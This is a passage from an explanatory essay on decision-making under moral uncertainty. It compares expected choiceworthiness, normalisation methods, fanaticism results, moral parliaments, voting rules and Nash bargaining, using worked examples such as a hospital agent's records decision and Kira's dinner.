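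That would explain what makes a rate correct, but not how to find it. On this view, each theory has infinitely many versions that differ only in their multipliers, and a person must decide how much credence to give each version. MacAskill and colleagues think she should do this roughly as philosophers do first-order ethics, by consulting intuitions about cases and more theoretical arguments. Two developers who disagree about the rate between welfare and rights would then be openly arguing about ethics.

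The developers couldn't easily avoid the argument by admitting that they don't know the rate. Suppose releasing the records is a gain of 2 on the welfare theory, and they think it equally likely to be a loss of 40 or a loss of 1 on the rights theory. The average loss is 20.5, so release scores (0.55 × 2) − (0.45 × 20.5), or about −8.1, and under MEC they should refuse it. But they could express the same doubt by fixing the loss at 1 and letting the gain be either 2 or 0.05, which keeps both ratios of loss to gain the same. The average gain is then 1.025, so release scores about 0.11, and under MEC they should choose it. They would have to decide which theory's stakes they are unsure about, and that is a further question about the two theories.

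### Giving each theory an equal say

The main alternative is to impose a scale. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best available option as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad. This is range normalisation:

score = (*u*(*a*) − worst) / (best − worst).

Every theory's scores then run from 0 to 1. Lockhart compared the principle to an election, in which each qualified voter's vote counts equally however strongly she feels. MacAskill and colleagues call the underlying idea "equal say", meaning that a theory's general influence over decisions should depend only on the agent's credence in it. Newberry and Ord's parliament is based on much the same idea.

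Sepielli objected that the choice of best and worst was arbitrary, since one could just as well equalise the gap between the best option and the average one. MacAskill and colleagues accept the objection and propose variance normalisation instead:

score = (*u*(*a*) − mean) / standard deviation.

The variance is the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. Variance voting chooses the option with the highest credence-weighted total of these scores. Researchers have since tried it in trained agents. MacAskill and colleagues intend it only for theories whose scores can't be compared, and would otherwise use the true exchange rate between them.

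They give two arguments that theories have equal say only if their scores have equal variance. The first starts from theories that give every option the same score, which never affect a decision. With two options, we can plot each theory as a point whose coordinates are its two scores, and these indifferent theories form a diagonal line. A theory at (3, 4) is close to the line and has little influence, while one at (−4, 1) is five times as far away and has much more. A theory's distance from the line is proportional to the standard deviation of its scores. This holds for any finite number of options, so giving theories equal distances means giving them equal variances. The second argument adapts the idea of voting power. If we don't know how credence will be divided among the theories, we can measure a theory's voting power by how much we expect a tiny increase in its credence to improve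 the outcome by that theory's standards. Equal variance is the only normalisation that gives every theory the same voting power in this sense.

The choice between range and variance matters most for absolute prohibitions. MacAskill and colleagues describe someone with 1% credence in a theory that forbids all lying and 99% in a utilitarianism whose worst outcome is 10 billion lives of agony. If the two theories' ranges across all possible options are equal, a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as that outcome is on the utilitarian one. She would then be forbidden to lie to a murderer to save her family, even if her credence in the prohibition fell to 0.000001%.

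Variance normalisation reduces this effect. Suppose an absolutist theory scores five options at 0 and five at 1, while another theory scores one at 0, eight at 0.5 and one at 1. Both have a range of 1, but their standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.22. Switching from equal range to equal variance therefore more than doubles the other theory's scale relative to the absolutist theory's. This gives someone who believes in absolute prohibitions a moral reason to prefer equal range.

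When only two options are available and the designer measures spread over those two, the choice between equal range and equal variance makes no difference. Each theory gives its preferred option 1 and the other 0 under equal range, or +1 and −1 under equal variance. The hospital agent releases the records by 0.55 to 0.45, as it would under My Favourite Theory, and a loss of 40,000 on the rights theory wouldn't change that. The usual reason for preferring MEC is that it takes such stakes into account, but here it doesn't.

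A designer could also discard the scores and use Borda points, which depend only on each theory's ranking. That avoids having to choose common units, but it treats a slight preference like an overwhelming one. Carr doubts that any credible theory contains so little information. A theory that only ranks options could place giving $5,000 to a malaria charity above giving $4,999, and both above bombing a school, but it would not imply that the bombing is much worse than giving one dollar less.

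### A hopeless grant application

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt test these methods on the case of Abdullah, who runs a grant programme and is unsure whether all sentient creatures count morally or only humans. He receives four applications.

| Application | All-species utilitarianism | Humans-only utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| a1: cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| a2: leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
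| a3: eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| a4: migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

The disease mostly affects humans but also harms some animals, so a3 is a compromise. Nobody should fund a4, because every other application is better on the all-species theory and at least as good on the humans-only theory. It seems obvious that Abdullah's choice among the first three shouldn't depend on whether anyone submitted a4.

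Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe the effect of a4 in words. The totals below are computed from their published table, with a credence of 0.5 in each theory. They are unweighted sums, because halving every total would not change the order. The variance figures omit the subtraction of the mean for the same reason.

| Method | Without a4: a1, a2, a3 | Winner | With a4: a1, a2, a3 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
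| Equal range | 1, 1, 1.4 | a3 | 1.857, 1, 1.829 | a1 |
| Equal variance | 4.67, 4.90, 5.68 | a3 | 2.45, 0.71, 2.42 | a1 |
| Borda | 0, 0, 0 | three-way tie | 2, 1, 2 | a1 and a3 tie |

Under equal range, adding a4 widens the all-species theory's range from 10 points to 70. On that theory, a3's 5-point advantage over a1 shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.07 after scaling, while a1's 1-point advantage on the humans-only theory stays at 0.1. The compromise loses because a4, an option nobody would choose, is terrible on the all-species theory.

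The flip is easier to understand as a change in the exchange rate between humans-only and all-species points. Abdullah should fund a3 if one humans-only point is worth between about 0.56 and 5 all-species points, a1 if it is worth more, and a2 if it is worth less. Adding a4 raises the rate from 1 to 7 under equal range and from about 0.9 to about 6 under equal variance, so both methods switch from a3 to a1. Under Borda scoring, a3 never wins outright, because the scores don't reflect that it is nearly as good for humans as a1.

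Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring each theory's spread only over the options that no other option dominates. Application a4 then has no effect on the scale, and a3 wins under both range and variance normalisation. But this repair works only because a4 is dominated. Suppose a4, the migraine research, is promising enough to score 10.1 on the humans-only theory instead of 0. It then has the highest score on that theory, so it is no longer dominated and counts towards the spread again. Equal range now gives a1 1.85, a3 1.82 and a4 only 1, and equal variance also picks a1, so a4 has again changed which of the other applications wins, although it has no chance of winning itself.

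MacAskill and colleagues admit that variance voting has this defect when it looks only at the available options. They are unsure how serious it is but tentatively prefer that version, partly because nobody could survey every conceivable option. They point out that theories, unlike voters, can't misreport their rankings to get a better result. But the people who put options in front of an agent can act strategically. A charity that wanted Abdullah to fund cash transfers could persuade someone to apply for the rat experiments.

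The repair also doesn't settle whether to equalise range or variance. If the designer chooses variance, she still needs a way to assign sizes to options, since splitting one option into two changes the average.

### When a tiny credence controls the decision

Giving theories equal say limits fanaticism. If theories keep their real stakes, one with very little credence can determine the decision. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects are not sentient but has read that about 10¹⁹ of them are alive at any one time, which is more than a billion for every human. (Their paper says insects outnumber humans or chickens by 11 or 12 orders of magnitude, which looks like a slip, but the argument still holds with the corrected figure.) If a sentient insect mattered as much as a person, a credence of one in a hundred million would be enough for insects to outweigh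 humanity. Heiyau therefore devotes almost all her time and money to a project she is almost sure is worthless.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that the problem isn't special to moral uncertainty, since a tiny chance of an enormous payoff causes the same trouble when the uncertainty is factual. Heiyau's doubt is arguably factual, because it concerns what insects can feel. But MacAskill and colleagues accept that infinite stakes would break MEC. An option that is infinitely wrong on one theory and infinitely right on another has an undefined total, and they think a real decision-maker will have some credence in both kinds of theory about every option. If an absolutist theory holds that lying is infinitely worse than failing to save a life, one of their suggestions is to treat lying as equally wrong on that theory and on utilitarianism, instead of treating saving a life as equally valuable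 on both. Saving a life then has only infinitesimal value on the absolutist theory. A person who gives this comparison even a small share of her credence can then tell a lie that saves ten people. Whether the absolutist theory determines her decision therefore depends on which value she chooses to treat as equal on both theories.

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such et al., 2023) formally studies which aggregation rules are open to such takeovers. In its example, the robot FROBO is in a burning residential building. There is a 50% chance that four people are behind the door on the left, and one collapsed person is visible on the right.

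| | Utilitarianism (0.99) | Deontology (0.01) | MEC total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

MEC sends FROBO to the right, against a theory with 99% of the credence. Szabo and colleagues call a rule *k*-fanatical if, whatever theories and options an agent starts with, one could add theories with a total credence of at most *k* that dictate the final ranking. The added theories dictate the final ranking if it matches the one they would produce alone and differs from the one the original theories would produce.

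They prove that MEC is *k*-fanatical for every *k* between 0 and 0.5. Maximin, which ignores credences and picks the option whose lowest score on any theory is highest, is also *k*-fanatical for every such *k*. A trimmed mean reduces the problem by discarding, for each option, the theories with the lowest and highest scores, up to a chosen credence at each end, and averaging the rest. Theories whose total credence is no more than that cutoff cannot dictate the choice, but theories with slightly more can. Ranking options by their credence-weighted median score avoids fanaticism completely. With a cutoff of 0.1, the trimmed mean discards deontology and sends FROBO to the left. The median also sends it left.

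The drawback is a loss of sensitivity to stakes. Szabo and colleagues note that once a theory has more than half the credence, the others have no effect on the median. The hospital agent would therefore release the records however serious the betrayal. Under the trimmed mean, the agent refuses if the cutoff is below 0.45 and releases the records if it is 0.45 or higher, so the developers may disagree about the cutoff too.

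Trimming also brings back the problem of how to count theories, because the rule discards only whole theories. Suppose releasing the records is a loss of 10 on the rights theory and the cutoff is 0.4. If the rights theory counts as one theory with a credence of 0.45, the rule keeps it and the agent refuses to release the records. If the designer divides it into ten identical versions, the rule discards eight of them and the agent releases the records.

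The proofs also assume that the theories already share a scale, and Szabo and Modgil set aside how theories get their scores. These rules can limit the damage from a bad conversion between the theories' scales, but they don't provide a way to convert them well.

Nick Beckstead has argued that every way of avoiding fanaticism has a serious drawback. Reducing the probability of a certain benefit by 1% while making the benefit a million times larger looks like an improvement. After two thousand such steps, the chance of getting anything is about two in a billion. If each step is an improvement and betterness is transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C), this tiny chance of a vast benefit is better than the original certainty. Someone who rejects that conclusion can either give up transitivity or deny that every step is an improvement. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt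 describe the second option as "timidity", a refusal to let even an arbitrarily large increase in payoff outweigh an arbitrarily small reduction in its probability.

The rules that resist fanaticism do have these drawbacks. The median is timid, since a theory whose credence falls from 0.51 to 0.49 can lose all its influence to a single rival, whatever the stakes. Equal say can violate transitivity because it reduces each choice between two options to a majority vote. If three equally credible theories rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, the agent chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A.

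### Who loses under equal say

Someone who accepts all-species utilitarianism thinks far more is at stake than her humans-only colleague does. In the example with a hundred humans and 800 animals, equal range shrinks her scores of 100 and 500 to 20 and 100, while the humans-only theory still gives 100 to the hundred humans. In the combined total, those humans count for only a fifth as much on her theory as on his, though she never thought humans mattered less. This gives her a first-order reason to reject equal say, whatever the next decision is about. In general, the more there is at stake on a theory, the more its believers lose under equal say.

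Leaving the theories' stakes unadjusted is no more neutral. MacAskill and colleagues consider equating total and average utilitarianism in a world with only one person, where adding a unit of happiness raises both the total and the average by one. On that scale, the total theory determines almost every decision about population in a world of billions. In an example they take from the philosopher Brian Hedden, a policy would quadruple a population of 6 billion and halve its average happiness. MEC favours the policy unless one is more than 99.99999999% confident in the average theory. If the theories are instead equated in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average theory determines almost everything. Believers in each theory would have an obvious reason to equate the two in whichever world gives their own theory more influence.

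Defenders of equal say have a good reply to the all-species utilitarian. They offer equal say as a way to decide when nobody can tell how the stakes compare across theories, without claiming that the stakes are equal. Any other scale, they argue, would favour some theory without a reason. MacAskill and colleagues add that if there is no fact about how two theories compare, it makes no sense to complain that one of them really has higher stakes. Sepielli rejects the appeal to fairness because, he argues, nobody can treat a theory unfairly. He also finds it odd that what a person ought to do should depend on which scaling method someone happened to choose.

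The reply is strongest when there is no exchange rate. If a rate exists but the designer doesn't know it, MacAskill and colleagues would spread credence over the possible rates, which restores some influence to the high-stakes versions. They would also side with the all-species utilitarian in her case, because her theory and the humans-only theory can be compared, since both give a human the same value. It is harder to find a shared value like this between a welfare theory and a rights theory. A rights theorist who insists that betrayal is far worse than any modest loss of welfare is asserting a rate because of her moral view. But whether any such rate exists is partly a metaphysical question, and a welfare theorist could agree with her that one does.

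In the two-option hospital case, their answer determines whether the agent releases the records. It refuses if the scores in the original table are comparable as they stand, and releases them under equal say. If the agent can also ask for consent, it does so whether one point on the rights theory is worth 1 point on the welfare theory, as when the scores are taken as they stand, or 0.05 points, as under equal range.

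## Choosing a voting rule

A parliament that votes doesn't have to put the theories' scores on a common scale, but it needs a voting rule. Newberry and Ord use Kira's dinner to compare several rules. Their three welfare theories are forms of utilitarianism, so each permits only the dish it ranks first. The fourth theory permits any dish without pork.

| | Human welfare (40%) | Vertebrate welfare (30%) | Animal welfare (10%) | No pork (20%) | Chance of being permissible |
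|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | permitted | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | 40% |
| Linguine with clams | forbidden | permitted | forbidden | permitted | 50% |
| Lentil curry | forbidden | forbidden | permitted | permitted | 30% |

My Favourite Theory picks the pie, and My Favourite Option picks the linguine, the dish most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord expect both MEC and their own parliament to pick the curry. Kira could therefore order any of the three dishes without changing her mind about ethics.

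MEC favours the curry over the linguine if the harm to the clams is more than eight times the enjoyment Kira would lose by choosing the curry. All three welfare theories count her enjoyment, and the pork prohibition ranks the two dishes equally. If *d* is her loss of enjoyment and *c* is the harm to the clams on the animal-welfare theory, the linguine's lead is 0.4*d* + 0.3*d* + 0.1(*d* − *c*), or 0.8*d* − 0.1*c*, which is negative when *c* is more than 8*d*. People can argue about whether the harm is that large. Newberry and Ord give no comparable condition for their parliament.

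### Bargaining as if a lottery will decide

Under proportional chances voting, the rule favoured in the proposal, delegates first negotiate. They can trade votes across motions, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise. Each delegate then votes for one option. A lottery picks the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, so an option with 30 of 100 votes has a 30% chance.

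The lottery gives a majority a reason to compromise. Suppose the hospital agent can release the records, refuse, or ask the patients for consent. If the option with the most votes wins, the 55 welfare delegates can release the records, which is worth 2 to them, and they have no reason to settle for consent, which is worth 1.8. Under the lottery, release has only a 55% chance, so the welfare delegates can expect 0.55 × 2 = 1.1 and would do better with consent. The rights delegates can expect 0.55 × −40 = −22 from the lottery but only −1 from consent, so they also gain by voting for consent.

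A real lottery sometimes picks an option almost nobody supports. Newberry and Ord therefore suggest that the delegates bargain and vote as if a lottery will decide, while in fact the option with the most votes wins. Bostrom had already described this trick in 2009. He wanted to remove the 50% threshold that gives a majority bloc absolute power, while avoiding the drawbacks of acting at random. The trick works only if the delegates don't know about it, which a designer can stipulate for imaginary delegates, though members of a real parliament would soon notice.

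This variant protects a minority only when the delegates can strike a deal. If the hospital agent can only release the records or refuse, the 45 rights delegates still lose, whereas a real lottery would give them a 45% chance of refusal.

The trick also creates a problem, because the delegates prepare for a lottery but the designer picks the option with the most votes. In Kira's parliament, the twenty no-pork delegates are indifferent between linguine and curry. Without any deals, the pie gets 40 votes, and the linguine gets 30 plus the votes of any no-pork delegates who choose it. If fewer than ten do, the pie wins, although 60 of the hundred delegates are firmly against it. The no-pork delegates see no need to prevent this, because in the lottery they expect, the pie's chance is 40% however the other votes divide.

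*Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggests some repairs. One is approval voting, in which each delegate can support several options. Another is to eliminate the weakest option in each round, with delegates forgetting the earlier rounds and believing each time that a lottery will follow. Under the second rule, if five no-pork delegates chose the linguine, the curry would go out with 25 votes, and the linguine would then beat the pie by 60 to 40. The repair works, but the linguine wins instead of the curry.

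### Would the delegates agree on curry?

Newberry and Ord reason that the animal-welfare delegates would try to talk others out of the linguine, and that everyone except the human-welfare delegates would try to talk others out of the pie. That leaves the curry, to which nobody strongly objects. This gives some delegates good reason to want a deal, but the human-welfare delegates, who rank the curry last, also need a reason to accept one. If dinner is the only issue the parliament is deciding, any lottery that gives the pie or the linguine some chance is better for them than curry for certain.

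A deal on linguine is easier to find. On the human-welfare theory, the curry scores 0, the pie scores 1, and the linguine scores *h*, somewhere in between. Without a deal, if the no-pork delegates split evenly, the pie and the linguine each have a 40% chance and the curry has 20%. That gives the human-welfare delegates an expected score of 0.4 + 0.4*h*. If they agree to vote for the linguine provided all the no-pork delegates do the same, its chance rises to 90% and their expected score becomes 0.9*h*, which is better for them if *h* is above 0.8. The no-pork delegates gain too, since the pie no longer has any chance. So if Kira likes linguine nearly as much as pork pie, the most obvious bargain leads to linguine.

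The other 60 delegates could not easily choose the curry without the human-welfare delegates either. The curry would need at least 41 votes to beat the pie's 40. The animal-welfare and no-pork delegates have only 30, so at least 11 vertebrate-welfare delegates would have to abandon the linguine, their first choice. With only one dinner to decide, nobody could probably offer them anything in return.

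The strength of an objection can be measured in two ways. The human-welfare delegates' objection to the curry is weak compared with the other delegates' objection to the pie, but this compares stakes across theories, which the parliament was supposed to make unnecessary. Their objection is also weak compared with their concerns in other decisions, such as those about Kira's health or career. Each delegate can make this second comparison within her own theory. It would explain why the human-welfare delegates might give up the pie, but only if the parliament had other decisions to trade over, and the example contains none.

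To make the verdict checkable, a designer would have to say how much each theory values each dish and each lottery over the dishes, which deals the delegates will strike, and what happens if they strike none. Rankings alone can't settle it. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* includes a contributor's example in which two theories have opposite favourites and both rank a third option, C, in the middle. The best choice depends on how much each theory values C, even when the rankings stay the same. If C is 99% as good as each theory's favourite, the delegates should choose it. If C is only 1% better than each theory's worst option, they may prefer to toss a coin between their favourites. If C gets one theory 90% of the way from worst to best and the other only 40%, a two-thirds chance of C and a one-third chance of the second theory's favourite gets each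 theory 60% of the way.

In comments quoted in the discussion, Bostrom also wanted to stop the delegates from blackmailing each other. He conceded that he had not fully specified this ban and had no rule for setting the agenda.

### When every method is a parliament

Newberry and Ord translate rival methods, including My Favourite Option, My Favourite Theory and MEC, into constitutions. My Favourite Option corresponds to approval voting, with delegates who approve every option their theory permits and never make deals or vote strategically. MEC is range voting, and each way of putting theories on a common scale corresponds to a different rule for filling in the ballot.

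Newberry and Ord acknowledge that if every method is some kind of parliament, then telling an uncertain person to consult her moral parliament doesn't tell her what to do. They reply that the translation makes the methods easier to compare and lets philosophers use results from political theory. But the defect of My Favourite Theory in Kira's case is that it ignores 60% of her credence, and that was just as clear before anyone called the method "dictatorship by plurality". The label makes the method sound bad, but people object to dictatorship mainly because of what it does to the people who live under it, and no one lives under My Favourite Theory in that sense.

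Bargaining does allow compromises that MEC would reject. Suppose the first of two theories has 60% credence and the second 40%, and their scores are comparable. Option A scores 10 on the first theory and 1 on the second, B scores 1 and 10, and a compromise, C, scores 6 on both. MEC picks A, by 6.4 to 6. Delegates who expect a lottery would compromise on C instead. With no deal, the lottery is worth 6.4 on the first theory and 4.6 on the second. If forty delegates from each side switch to C, those values rise to 6.8 and 5, so both sides gain, and C wins by 80 votes to 20. When equal numbers switch from each side like this, C wins whenever the smaller side has more than a quarter of the delegates. MEC picks C only if the smaller side has more than four ninths.

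Newberry and Ord think a parliament might also choose weaker compromises that MEC could never recommend, whatever the credences and the exchange rate. A compromise that scores 5 on both theories is an example, because some mixture of A and B scores higher on both. For the same reason, delegates who judge lotteries by their average score would reject it under Newberry and Ord's own procedure. If forty delegates from each side switched to it, the lottery's value would fall to 6 on the first theory and 4.2 on the second, leaving both sides worse off. To get this compromise, the designer would have to make the delegates averse to risk, which only some moral theories recommend.

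### Theories that only rank options

The bargains above require knowing how much better one option is than another. If the theories provide only rankings, MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda rule. Suppose that in Kira's case the animal-welfare theory ranks the pie below the linguine, because pigs suffer more than clams. The linguine then wins with a score of 80, while the pie and the curry score −40 each. If the theory instead ranks the pie above the linguine, the linguine's score falls to 60, but it still wins easily.

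One argument for Borda uses the example of a judge, Julia, who is confident that a defendant is innocent but knows that a crowd will riot if he goes free today. She can find him guilty, call for a retrial, or find him innocent. A utilitarian theory with 35% of her credence ranks the options in that order. Common-sense morality, with 34%, puts the retrial first and the guilty verdict last. A deontological theory, with 31%, puts the innocent verdict first, the retrial second and the guilty verdict last. Under both My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option, she would convict him despite believing he is innocent. Under Borda, the retrial wins with 68 points, against −8 for the innocent verdict and −60 for the guilty one. The two simpler rules don't take into account Julia's certainty that the retrial is at least second best.

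Voting theorists often prefer Condorcet methods, which pick any option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. A Condorcet method would also choose the retrial. MacAskill and colleagues compare Condorcet methods and Borda to two ways of judging a tennis tournament. One player narrowly wins every match, while another loses narrowly to her but beats everyone else easily. A Condorcet method would pick the first player as the winner, and Borda would pick the second. MacAskill and colleagues admit it isn't obvious which approach is right for moral uncertainty.

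MacAskill and colleagues decide against Condorcet methods because becoming more confident in a theory can lead to a choice that is worse by that theory's standards. They cite a proof that every Condorcet method sometimes has this problem. For example, Jane, a military commander, has to get aid through enemy territory and divides her credence among five theories. The one she finds least plausible forbids killing civilians or engineers as a means to an end. Under a popular Condorcet method, she should arm her soldiers heavily. She then hears a good argument for the prohibition, and her credence in it rises from one sixteenth to a quarter. Under the same method, she should now bomb a munitions factory and kill ten engineers, which the prohibition ranks below arming her soldiers. The Borda rule avoids this problem, and in Jane's case the same change in credence moves its recommendation from bombing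 a hospital, which the prohibition ranks last, to arming the soldiers.

This argument is better than the judge's case because it doesn't depend on which verdict anyone wants. MacAskill and colleagues warn against relying on cases, since cases nobody has thought of may count against their own rule.

### What the impossibility theorems show

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule for three or more options can meet four attractive conditions at once. The rule must turn any set of voters' rankings into a single consistent ranking. It must rank one option above another if every voter does. Its ranking of two options must depend only on how voters rank those two. No single voter may determine the result whatever the others want.

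Applied to theories, this explains why each rule for rankings has some defect. My Favourite Theory lets one theory decide everything. Borda violates the condition about pairs, so adding a second way of flipping the switch could change what Sophie should do about the runaway train. Pairwise majority voting can produce cycles. Adjusting the weights to the situation, as Szabo and Modgil do, can violate the condition about unanimous preferences, although MEC with fixed weights satisfies it. In the *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* discussion, one contributor would happily drop the condition about pairs, but another replies that something like it is needed to stop near-copies of an option from changing the winner.

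Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only rankings, so it doesn't show that moral uncertainty has no good solution. It doesn't rule out MEC when theories' scores really are comparable, and it doesn't directly cover a parliament whose delegates bargain based on how much they care. It also doesn't show that choosing which condition to drop is a moral choice. A welfare theorist and a rights theorist could agree to drop the condition about pairs, and two welfare theorists could disagree about it.

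The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that if three or more options can win and the rule involves neither chance nor a dictator, some voter will sometimes do better by misstating her ranking. Newberry and Ord avoid this by stipulating that the delegates don't misrepresent their preferences. That is easier when the designer writes down each theory's ranking herself than when the rankings come from people. *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources* (Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues) describes software that represents participants as delegates with different moral outlooks. A participant who wants more money for hospital antivirals could overstate how much weight she gives to people in immediate danger, and the designer can't simply stipulate that she won't.

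### Who gains from which rule

Some preferences about voting rules depend on how many delegates a theory has rather than on its content. The welfare theorist with 55 delegates does well when the most votes win, and the rights theorist with 45 would prefer a lottery. If the numbers were reversed, their preferences would be too. They might therefore agree on a rule before they know how many delegates each theory will get. Developers who already know the numbers will find it harder to agree, but they will be divided by who has the majority rather than by whether welfare matters more than rights.

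If each theory could veto any option it forbids, Kira couldn't eat anything, because at least two theories forbid each dish. A designer would have to limit the veto to grave wrongs, which would leave the curry, since only the pie and the linguine face grave objections. This is close to the reasoning that Newberry and Ord gave for the curry, and it may explain why their verdict seems right even though bargaining doesn't clearly lead to it. But in every decision, such a veto favours theories with serious prohibitions, however little credence they have. In the hospital, it would block release whether the rights theory had 45 delegates or one. Rights theorists therefore have a moral reason to support a rule that welfare theorists have a moral reason to oppose.

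Other rules favour particular views less openly. Rethink Priorities, a research group, considers people who think no gain in income could make up for losing a life. These people have very little influence if a designer takes the median of everyone's values, but they can have much more under MEC, approval voting, or a rule that protects the least satisfied delegate. Rethink Priorities finds it hard to say which method is right for a given problem. Someone who holds this extreme view has a reason to reject the median before she knows what the decision is about. Clatterbuck and colleagues offer eight rules and propose to model participants' preferences about how to decide as well as their moral values. This records their disagreement about the rule, but settling it requires another rule.

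One can defend a voting rule without looking at who wins. People can accept, whatever theory they hold, that more confidence in a theory shouldn't make the decision worse by that theory's standards. But approval voting and Borda both pass this test, and they can give different results, as they do in Julia's case. To single out Borda, MacAskill and colleagues need a further principle, Cancellation. Under Cancellation, all the options are equally appropriate if, for every pair, a person thinks each option is equally likely to be the better one.

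Suppose someone gives half her credence to a theory that ranks three options A, B, C and half to one that ranks them C, B, A. By Cancellation, all three options tie. A cautious person might prefer B, because neither theory ranks it last. MacAskill and colleagues reply that maximizing expected choiceworthiness is neutral about risk, so a rule for rankings should be too. Their reply is consistent, but it won't persuade someone whose moral theory tells her to avoid the worst outcome, because that theory gives her a moral reason to choose B and so to reject Cancellation.

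## Choosing a bargaining rule and the outcome if no deal is reached

Newberry and Ord were making an informed guess when they predicted that Kira's delegates would settle on the lentil curry, because their proposal doesn't say which deal the delegates would strike. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt instead use a formula from bargaining theory, the branch of economics that studies how people divide the benefits of cooperating. They leave out the voting and treat the moral theories as parties to a negotiation. The formula requires an assumption about what happens if the parties never agree.

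### The Nash rule

Bargaining theorists call the outcome without a deal the disagreement point. A party's gain from a deal is how much better the deal is for her than the disagreement point. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proved that only one rule for choosing deals meets four conditions, which Kaczmarek and colleagues list. First, multiplying one party's scores by a positive number must not change the deal. Second, the deal must not be Pareto-dominated. Third, parties in identical positions must do equally well. Fourth, removing an option the parties would not have chosen must not change their choice.

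Nash's rule picks the deal with the highest product of gains. If one deal gives two parties gains of 4 each and another gives them 2 and 6, the totals are equal but the products are 16 and 12, so the rule picks the even deal.

Moral theories usually have unequal credences, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a weighted version. It raises each theory's gain to the power of its credence and picks the option *a* with the highest value of

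(*u*₁(*a*) − *d*₁)^*p*₁ × (*u*₂(*a*) − *d*₂)^*p*₂.

Here *u*₁(*a*) is option *a*'s score on theory 1, *d*₁ is the disagreement point's score on that theory, and *p*₁ is the credence in it. An option qualifies only if it is at least as good as the disagreement point on every theory. Lotteries between options also count as options, and a lottery's score on each theory is the average of its options' scores, weighted by their probabilities.

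The rule needs no exchange rate between theories. If a designer multiplies all the rights theory's scores by 1,000, its gain from every option grows a thousandfold. Because the theory has a credence of 0.45, every product grows by the same factor, 1,000^0.45, and the same option wins. Adding a constant to a theory's scores also makes no difference, because it cancels out in the subtraction. The result is also the same whether the designer counts utilitarianism as one theory with a credence of 0.9 or as ten identical versions with 0.09 each, because the ten exponents add up to 0.9.

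The Nash rule still responds to how much each theory has at stake by its own standards. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a choice in which each theory scores its favourite option at 1, its rival's favourite at 0, and a compromise at 0.7. With (0, 0) as the disagreement point, the Nash rule and MEC with equal ranges both select the compromise for any credence between 0.3 and 0.7. They differ outside that interval. At a credence of 0.8 in the first theory, MEC selects that theory's favourite, while the Nash rule selects a lottery with a one-third chance of the favourite and a two-thirds chance of the compromise.

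### What happens if the delegates don't agree

When talks between a union and an employer fail, something happens as a result, such as a strike. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that nothing comparable follows when imaginary delegates fail to agree, so the designer has to choose the outcome, called the disagreement point. One candidate they consider gives each theory the worst score it assigns to any available option, even if no single option is worst for every theory. Another is a "random dictator", a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding equals the agent's credence in it. A third is an outside default, such as doing nothing.

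The choice matters in the hospital case, where the agent can release the records, ask the patients for consent or refuse. With the same credences and scores as before, the formula gives these results:

| If the delegates reach no deal | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Each theory gets its worst score | Asks for consent |
| A random dictator decides | Asks for consent |
| The agent refuses | Refuses |
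| The agent releases the records | Releases them |

If the default is refusal, the rights delegates already have their favourite outcome and will accept nothing else. The same is true of the welfare delegates if the default is release.

If the default is to do nothing, the rights delegates have a veto, so the default isn't neutral. A rights theorist may think they should have one, since many theories of rights treat doing harm as worse than allowing it. A welfare theorist would see withholding the records as one of the options, and one that may harm future patients. People who disagree about the default will therefore often be repeating their disagreement about ethics. If the hospital already shares its records automatically, they might also disagree about what counts as doing nothing.

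Neither of the first two defaults favors a particular option, and both lead the agent to ask for consent. Two developers who want different things from the agent could accept either default. But the worst-score default is flawed because a hopeless option can change it. In Abdullah's grant-making case, including the rat experiments changes the choice from disease eradication to cash transfers unless the designer ignores dominated options.

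A budget split shows how much power the default can have. An agent must divide a fund between two charities, A and B. Theory 1, with a credence of 0.6, scores each division by the share that goes to A, and theory 2, with 0.4, scores it by the share that goes to B. The product is highest when A's share is

0.6 + 0.4*d*₁ − 0.6*d*₂,

or the nearest possible share if this falls below 0 or above 1. The table gives illustrations computed from this formula, not examples from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt.

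| Disagreement point (theory 1, theory 2) | Share to A |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 60% |
| (−0.5, 0) | 40% |
| (−2, 0) | nothing |
| (0, −2) | everything |

A score of −0.5 means that failure is worse on theory 1 than giving the whole fund to B. This might be because the agent would freeze all spending, forcing an existing programme run by A to close. Theory 1's delegates then have more to fear from a breakdown, so they accept less. In the third row, they fear it so much that they settle for getting nothing, even though their theory is more credible.

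The same effect can bring back fanaticism. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt work out when the rule will choose *a*₂, the favourite of a low-credence theory 2, over *a*₁, the favourite of theory 1. It does so when

*p*₂/*p*₁ > [(*u*₁(*a*₁) − *u*₁(*a*₂)) / (*u*₁(*a*₂) − *d*₁)] × [(*u*₂(*a*₂) − *d*₂) / (*u*₂(*a*₂) − *u*₂(*a*₁))].

In the budget case, suppose theory 2's credence is only 0.01 and the disagreement point is (−100, 0). The left side is 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101, and the right side is (1/100) × (1/1) = 0.01. The condition holds, so charity B gets the whole fund even though the designer thinks theory 2 is 99% likely to be false. This is another computed illustration, and an extreme one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say it is unclear whether real cases meet the condition. B can't get the whole fund here if the disagreement point is each theory's worst available score, because both theories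 then start from 0 and B gets 1%.

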